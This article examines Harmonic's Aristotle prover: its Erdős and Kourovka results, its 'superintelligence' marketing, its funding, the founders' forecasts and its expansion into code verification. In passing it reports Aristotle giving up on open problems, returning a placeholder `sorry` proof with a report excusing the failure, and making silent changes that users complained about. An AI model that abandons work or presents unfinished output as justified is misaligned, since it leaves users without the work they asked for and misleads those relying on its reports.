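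Timothy Chow, another participant in the thread, was discussing AI mathematics in general rather than Harmonic. He defended the ingenuity that contests reward, because many papers in technical fields solve hard problems through a short, clever use of standard tools. But he thought computers would also have to develop large-scale plans of attack to excel at research. His example was the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long proof that mathematicians could complete only by dividing it into parts and working on each separately.

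Such planning requires good conjectures, by which Chow meant ones whose solutions would produce tools for other problems. In Chow's view, Erdős's talent for finding these is a major reason why his problems are so famous. Problem 124 tested very little of this ability, because Erdős had supplied the question and the solution used a standard tool. Harmonic had not claimed that Aristotle could do what Chow described, but a system better than any human at mathematics would need to.

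### Problems 481, 1026 and 728

Aristotle's next success, on Problem 481, came within days. The problem starts with the number 1 and several rules of the form "multiply by a, then add b". Each round applies every rule to every number from the round before. The question is whether some round must contain the same number twice if the fractions 1/a, one for each rule, add up to more than 1. With the rules 2x, 2x + 1 and 2x + 2, the first round gives 2, 3 and 4, and the second contains 6 twice.

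This also has a short proof. If no round contained a repeat, the sum of the reciprocals of a round's numbers could grow only about in proportion to the number of rounds. But the condition on the fractions makes that sum grow exponentially, so some round must contain a repeat. Aristotle found a proof without help, but David Klarner had published one in 1982. Bloom put both 124 and 481 "definitely on the easy end" of the collection, but added that he did not mean to diminish the accomplishment.

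Problem 1026 was more of a joint effort. Given a list of n different positive numbers, the problem is to find the largest share of their total that some rising or falling subsequence is guaranteed to contain. Alexeev used Aristotle to prove an important special case: when n is a perfect square k², the share is 1/k, so four numbers always allow at least half. A 2016 paper turned out to contain this result already. Tao credited the full solution to a mix of existing literature, online collaboration and AI tools. He used DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to explore other values of n, and Lawrence Wu connected the question to a known problem about packing squares.

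The solution to problem 728, in January 2026, had the strongest claim to be new. It came from Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had been giving batches of Erdős problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Barreto had announced a solution to problem 333 on Christmas morning, but within hours another user found that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto called the experience "gut-wrenching" and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

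Problem 728 concerns how much larger a + b can be than n if a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. Erdős's wording allowed trivial solutions, so the website's users had to reconstruct what he meant. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a readable version of the resulting Lean proof. The proof shows that a + b − n can be as large as any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n, even when a and b are both well below n.

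The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the excess. It must then show, one prime at a time, that the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and doubling it takes two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 4 but not by 8. The proof needs an m with many carries for every small prime, but with none of m + 1, …, m + k divisible by an unusually high power of such a prime. Counting the unsuitable values shows that they cannot fill the range from M to 2M when M is large, so a suitable m exists.

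This argument is more substantial than the one for problem 124, though its methods were familiar. Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt, and in the spirit of the reconstructed question. He added that the problem's wording was corrected late, which helped explain why no earlier solution existed. He noted that in most previous cases, someone had later found an earlier solution in the literature.

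Pomerance soon showed that the earlier literature had come close to a solution. *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026) extends the methods of his paper from about a decade earlier to prove the divisibility for almost all m, not just one in each range. The result also allows k up to exp(0.8√(log m)), which eventually exceeds any constant multiple of log m. The AI proof was still the first to address problem 728 explicitly.

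GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument for Problem 728, and Barreto then used Aristotle to formalize it in Lean and certify it. Alexeev later ran Aristotle again to simplify the formal proof. The subtitle of Sothanaphan's paper refers to "Aristotle's Lean proof", which makes the credit easy to misread, but Sothanaphan credits the solution to the two systems together, with Barreto operating them. The Harmonic employee who discussed the result on Hacker News also thought that Aristotle had probably worked from an English proof. Problem 728 is therefore better evidence that Aristotle can formalize and check a new proof than that it can discover one.

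## The word "superintelligence", startup promotion and the record

When Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was getting closer by the minute, the term already had several meanings, all from Harmonic and its investors.

The plainest claim came from an investor, Jan Hammer, who wrote for the venture capital firm Index Ventures in September 2024 that Harmonic was on a path to "the first AI with mathematical capabilities superior to humans" (*Solving the AI Reasoning Gap*). In its July 2025 press release, Harmonic defined mathematical superintelligence (MSI) as AI that "guarantees accuracy and eliminates hallucinations", which sets no level of ability. In the same release, Harmonic described Aristotle's model as "designed to solve mathematical problems at a level far exceeding human capabilities". It also credited Aristotle's accuracy to its "use of MSI", as if MSI were a technique.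 Harmonic came close to that last sense again in a 2026 promotional postcard, where it wrote that it was forging MSI by combining theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement".

Harmonic's wording about MSI also shifted toward the present tense. Its founding announcement called the journey to MSI "just beginning". By July 2025 it was launching the "first" MSI app. *The AI agent that proves software correct* (2026), a Harmonic sign-up page, invites visitors to "Experience Mathematical Superintelligence", from which they could reasonably conclude that it already exists.

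### Which meanings can be tested

The claim of guaranteed accuracy is the easiest to test. Achim told TechCrunch that within quantitative domains "we actually do guarantee that there's no hallucinations", a remark that appears in The Decoder's *AI startup tackles bottleneck where people spend more time checking AI content*. Anyone can run a proof through Lean and read the statement it proves. But a program that could prove only 2 + 2 = 4 would also pass this test, so passing it is not evidence of superintelligence.

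Test results can't disprove the claim that a model is "designed to" exceed human capabilities, because the claim describes what the designers want. A model that solves no olympiad problems could still fit the description.

Superiority to humans is a substantive claim, but it needs a standard of comparison. In a 2024 interview on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*, Tenev spoke of a system that solves problems "in excess of any human", then of one that would give Terence Tao "a run for his money", and thought it was a couple of years away. These standards differ, since a system could challenge Tao and still lose. Testing either would require problems that neither side had seen and agreed limits on time and computing.

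In the same interview Tenev suggested measuring a problem's difficulty by the number of lines of Lean in its solution. This measure is not very informative, because the count depends on how much Mathlib already contains and how wordy the prover's code is. A very short proof can also go unnoticed for decades, as problem 124 showed.

Whether an AI counts as superintelligent at mathematics also depends on what mathematical ability includes. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, take up Tao's view that solving problems was always a proxy for deeper goals, such as insight and new concepts. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, mocks a profession whose unwritten rules reserve the best jobs for people who "proved the hardest theorems" and count exposition against them. Neither piece is aimed at Harmonic, but if they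 are right, an AI could prove more theorems than anyone alive and still lack much of what makes a great mathematician. Harmonic's founders also describe something narrower than "better than any human" suggests. Achim told Sequoia's interviewers that mathematicians would still choose what to work on and interpret the results.

Achim also argued that progress would not stop at the human level. A system that learns a board game by playing against itself eventually reaches the best possible strategy, after which more computing adds nothing. Mathematics has no such ceiling, he argued, so a system that trains on its own verified proofs can keep improving. But even if mathematics is endless, a particular system could stall far short of what people can do. Achim acknowledged part of this difficulty when he said that Lean confirms whether an answer is correct but does not show whether the system is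 getting closer to one.

In July 2026 Harmonic began work on a more relevant test with the American Institute of Mathematics. According to Axios' *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark* (2026), they started with more than 50 number theory problems chosen by mathematicians, some of them open research questions. The benchmark is meant to measure whether models give correct answers and whether they help mathematicians make progress. The partners plan to publish the materials and let others contribute results, which matters because the institute's director, Sergei Gukov, is also listed as an author of Harmonic's technical report.

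### The money and the hype objection

Harmonic raised $295 million in three rounds while it was making these claims. The valuations below include the new cash, so dividing the amount raised by the valuation gives the share of the company sold in each round.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $75 million | $325 million | 23% |
| July 2025 | $100 million | nearly $900 million | about 11% |
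| November 2025 | $120 million | $1.45 billion | 8% |

Harmonic's valuation rose almost 4.5 times in 14 months, during which the main public evidence of Aristotle's ability was its contest and benchmark scores. The hype objection is that Harmonic was promoting itself to investors and users with a word that means far more than those scores showed. The gap is large in Hammer's article, which moves from a 90% score on MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school problems, to "staggering" implications and the next great scientific breakthrough.

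Harmonic announced its funding round on November 25, days before Tenev publicized the Erdős result, so that publicity can hardly have raised the round's valuation. A valuation also reflects expected future earnings, which makes it poor evidence that Aristotle was superhuman or that the word "superintelligence" fooled anyone.

The best-known criticisms of Harmonic's results were not about the word "superintelligence". Riehl objected to comparing AI systems with students, and Bloom objected to treating an easy proof as something new. Baez criticized how Harmonic described its Erdős results, which is closer to a complaint about promotion.

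One defense of the name is that ambitious goals attract talented people. Harmonic used its goal this way. Its founding announcement ends by inviting readers who share the mission to join, and Hammer's article ends with a link to job openings. A small company competing with OpenAI and Google for researchers has good reason to set an ambitious goal in public, but that doesn't justify putting the goal's name on an app.

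Harmonic has also made its IMO proofs public, which is strong evidence that the results are real. But the proofs are of olympiad problems, so they do not justify the term "mathematical superintelligence".

Opinions at the end of 2025 varied considerably by source. In its report on the November funding, SiliconANGLE (2025) wrote that researchers had already used Aristotle to "create novel discoveries". Days later, Bloom put problem 124 at the level of a competition problem. Both descriptions are defensible, since a discovery can be new and easy. Harmonic had by then produced a few minor results and a prover that was very good at short, precise statements, but nothing that justified the word "superintelligence".

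Achim later conceded much of Bloom's point. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast interview recorded after the VERINA result, he placed open problems on a spectrum. It ran from problems that had "technically been open but nobody really cares about", through ones that perhaps a hundred mathematicians try once or twice a year, to the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. But he also listed Erdős problems "unsolved for thirty or forty years" among Harmonic's achievements, without saying where they belonged on the spectrum.

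### The founders' forecasts and the results of 2026

In 2024, Sequoia's interviewers asked Harmonic's founders when they would win the IMO and a Millennium Prize. Tenev's guesses can now be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| IMO: "Maybe 2024" | Harmonic reported a gold-level score in July 2025 |
| Navier–Stokes: "might be 2026" | Resolved in 2026 with AI help |
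| Riemann hypothesis: 2029 | Proved in November 2026 with AI help |

These were excellent predictions about AI, and if anything too cautious, though many people would have laughed at them in 2024. Brune and van Erven list the Navier–Stokes problems, about the equations of fluid flow, and the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of primes, among those resolved with "substantial help from AI systems". The predictions were much less accurate about Harmonic, which produced neither result.

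Harmonic made a softer forecast when it announced its July 2025 funding, writing that "before too long" Aristotle would help solve significant open problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Harmonic gave no date and did not define "significant", so the forecast is hard to prove wrong.

Achim's forecast for 2030, from the podcast, is far bolder. He expects "theoretical explanations for everything, basically". Physicists might have five consistent theories that unify quantum mechanics with general relativity, and would have to build new colliders to find out which is true. The host, Nathan Labenz, called it "about as grand a vision as I've heard anywhere". Achim added that he was describing where things end up "asymptotically", which is hard to reconcile with a date four years away. "Everything, basically" is too vague to test, but physicists can check in 2030 whether they have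 several complete theories that fit all existing data.

The results of 2026 vindicated one part of Harmonic's founding bet and counted against another. The founders expected AI mathematics to need formal proofs. They also bet on teaching a model mathematics directly, while larger companies mostly let mathematical skill emerge as general models grew.

The case for formal proofs now looks very strong. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that OpenAI announced hundreds of results on October 6, about a third of them with formal proofs. In September Anthropic had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using agents that wrote some 13 million lines of code, and by November it could do it in 30 hours. Achim said in the podcast that the debate between formal and informal mathematics was "settled". The trend clearly favors formal proofs, but his claim goes too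 far, since most of OpenAI's results came without them.

Harmonic's bet on specialization looks weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic produced these results with general-purpose models and then used Lean to certify them. Both companies have vastly more money and computing power than Harmonic, so their success does not show that Harmonic's approach is worse for a given budget. But Axiom Math, a startup much more like Harmonic, also overtook it in formalization. Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 correctable errors in 47 of the published papers.

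Harmonic's founding bet was also about making long proofs understandable. Achim recalled that in 2023 he and Tenev imagined asking a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis and getting back 100,000 pages. They would have to throw the pages away, because there was probably a mistake somewhere and nobody could understand them. Lean catches the mistakes, and Achim said that it also makes such output "digestible for humans".

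*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from September 2026 that consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. Some 10,000 agents produced it in 88 hours, and no human had read it in full. Gamburd argues that a proof used to certify that a theorem was true and also let another person see why, and that OpenAI had done only the certifying. Gamburd was criticizing OpenAI and its competitors in general and did not single out Harmonic, but Tenev had already accepted the situation Gamburd objects to. "Nobody's reading a 5,000-page math proof," Tenev said on the podcast, and he gave this as the reason mathematics must become formal. Gamburd would say that nothing should count as mathematics until someone has understood it. More verification cannot settle this disagreement, because both accept that the theorem is true.

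### The "autonomous mathematician"

In March 2026 Tenev introduced a new version of the system, Aristotle Agent, as "the world's first autonomous mathematician". Harmonic said the agent could take a problem in plain English and work on it for up to 24 hours without help. The company also reported that the agent placed first on ProofBench, a test of formal proofs, by 15%.

The claim to be "first" is doubtful because GPT-5.2 had found the argument for problem 728 two months earlier, and Tao judged that it had done so more or less autonomously. Testing the claim of "autonomous" would require a record of everything people did, and Harmonic's own research provides a good one.

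van Doorn, Judin and colleagues (2026), in *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook*, present Aristotle's solutions to eight problems from a well-known collection in group theory. One had been in the collection since 1969. The collection's editors described the first two solutions, submitted in March, as the first in its history to come from an AI. This is Harmonic's best mathematical work of the year, and it is clearly research.

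Problem 18.50 gives an idea of the level. In a group, the order of multiplication can matter, so n elements have n! products, one for each order, and some of these may be equal. Stefan Kohl asked online in 2013 whether the number of different products can be any k from 1 to n!. Aristotle's construction is elegant and quick to explain. It gives each order a code based on its inversions, the pairs that appear in the wrong order, and builds a group in which the product records the code. If aⱼ is the number of inversions in which j is the larger member, then for three elements a₂ can be 0 or 1 and a₃ can be 0, 1 or 2. The code a₂ + 2a₃ therefore takes each value from 0 to 5 exactly once, giving six different products. If the group keeps only the remainder when the code is divided by k, exactly k products are left. With k = 4, codes 0 and 4 give the same product, as do 1 and 5.

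Van Doorn and colleagues use "autonomously" to mean that nobody told Aristotle which mathematical steps to take. They are open about what people did do. They avoided famous problems and preferred ones that suited Aristotle's strength in finding examples and counterexamples. They also had to overcome its "propensity to give up on open problems". Their methods included restating a problem so that Aristotle would not recognize it as open, asking for an outline first, and turning a hard step into a separate lemma. Deciding which step to separate comes close to mathematical guidance, even if the person never says how to prove it, and a system that needs this much help is not very autonomous.

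The same habit may explain one of the failures in *LeanMarathon*. After more than 24 hours on a published proof, Aristotle returned a 24-line file whose only theorem had `sorry` in place of a proof. The accompanying report cited another company's formalization of the proof as evidence that the task "typically requires a dedicated team effort".

Like problem 124, problem 21.149 was weaker as written than its proposer had intended. Aristotle answered the written version, but the stronger question is still open. Harmonic's researchers left the problem out of their count of eight, so they counted more carefully than the company had for its Erdős problems. For problem 21.24, they share credit with M. Rundström, whose solution is dated two months before theirs.

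Harmonic's other results that year were smaller and often came from an exchange with people. For *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026), Aristotle settled two published problems and, when asked whether its work resolved any others, found two more. For *Gaps in Multiplicative Sidon Sets* (2026), it proved one theorem, the human authors found a stronger one on a related question, and Aristotle formalized that too, taking two published results as assumptions. *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026) followed in October, and its first proofs were Aristotle's. One author, M. B. Nathanson, studied them, used Aristotle's chat interface to clarify the reasoning, and wrote new proofs that borrow some of its methods. These machine-made proofs led to the human understanding that Gamburd wants, but only because a mathematician worked through them.

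Harmonic's year would have been astonishing by 2024 standards. It looks less impressive mainly because of what OpenAI and Anthropic did in the same months.

### Software and chips

On October 27, 2026, Harmonic extended Aristotle to programs in C and chip designs in Verilog, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. According to Harmonic's product page, *Aristotle*, which has the heading "Code, proven correct", an ordinary compiler with no AI translates the code into Lean. The user either writes the required properties as assertions in the code or describes them in English for Aristotle to turn into a theorem. Aristotle then looks for a proof and reports each property as proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unresolved.

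Listing the unresolved properties and the assumptions behind each proof is an improvement on the silent changes that early users complained about, but specifications can still be incomplete. The page uses the example of Heartbleed, a bug that made servers send back private data from memory, and the property to prove is "The response is never longer than the request." A server that sent the right number of bytes from the wrong part of memory would satisfy that property.

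A striking early example comes from DIII-D, a fusion research facility in San Diego. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) traced it to a workshop abstract by researchers at General Atomics. In four hours, working from one research paper and a 254-word prompt, Aristotle recreated a piece of C code, wrote a Verilog version, and proved that the two agree bit for bit. The proof rules out differences between the versions, but it would not catch a misreading of the paper that affected both in the same way. In a separate exercise, Aristotle found several rare errors in Verilog that the facility was already using, which the researchers said could have taken days to find by hand. This result is perhaps more persuasive, because finding errors in working equipment is useful whatever one thinks of the specification.

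This move fulfils a plan as old as the company, so it would be unfair to call it a retreat from mathematics. Harmonic's founding announcement said its approach would be "immediately applicable" in chip design, aerospace, industrial systems and healthcare, though the move came more than two years later. Sequoia Capital lists verifying software for safety-critical domains among the company's aims. When Aristotle was tested on VERINA, Harmonic wrote that it had expected from its early days that mathematical skill would carry over to software.

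It changes which meaning of MSI matters. An engineer checking a chip needs guaranteed accuracy and has little use for a machine that is better at mathematics than Terence Tao. Harmonic's new product page does not mention superintelligence. The company can succeed at this business even if OpenAI and Anthropic prove all the famous theorems, as long as its tools are cheaper or easier to trust than theirs.
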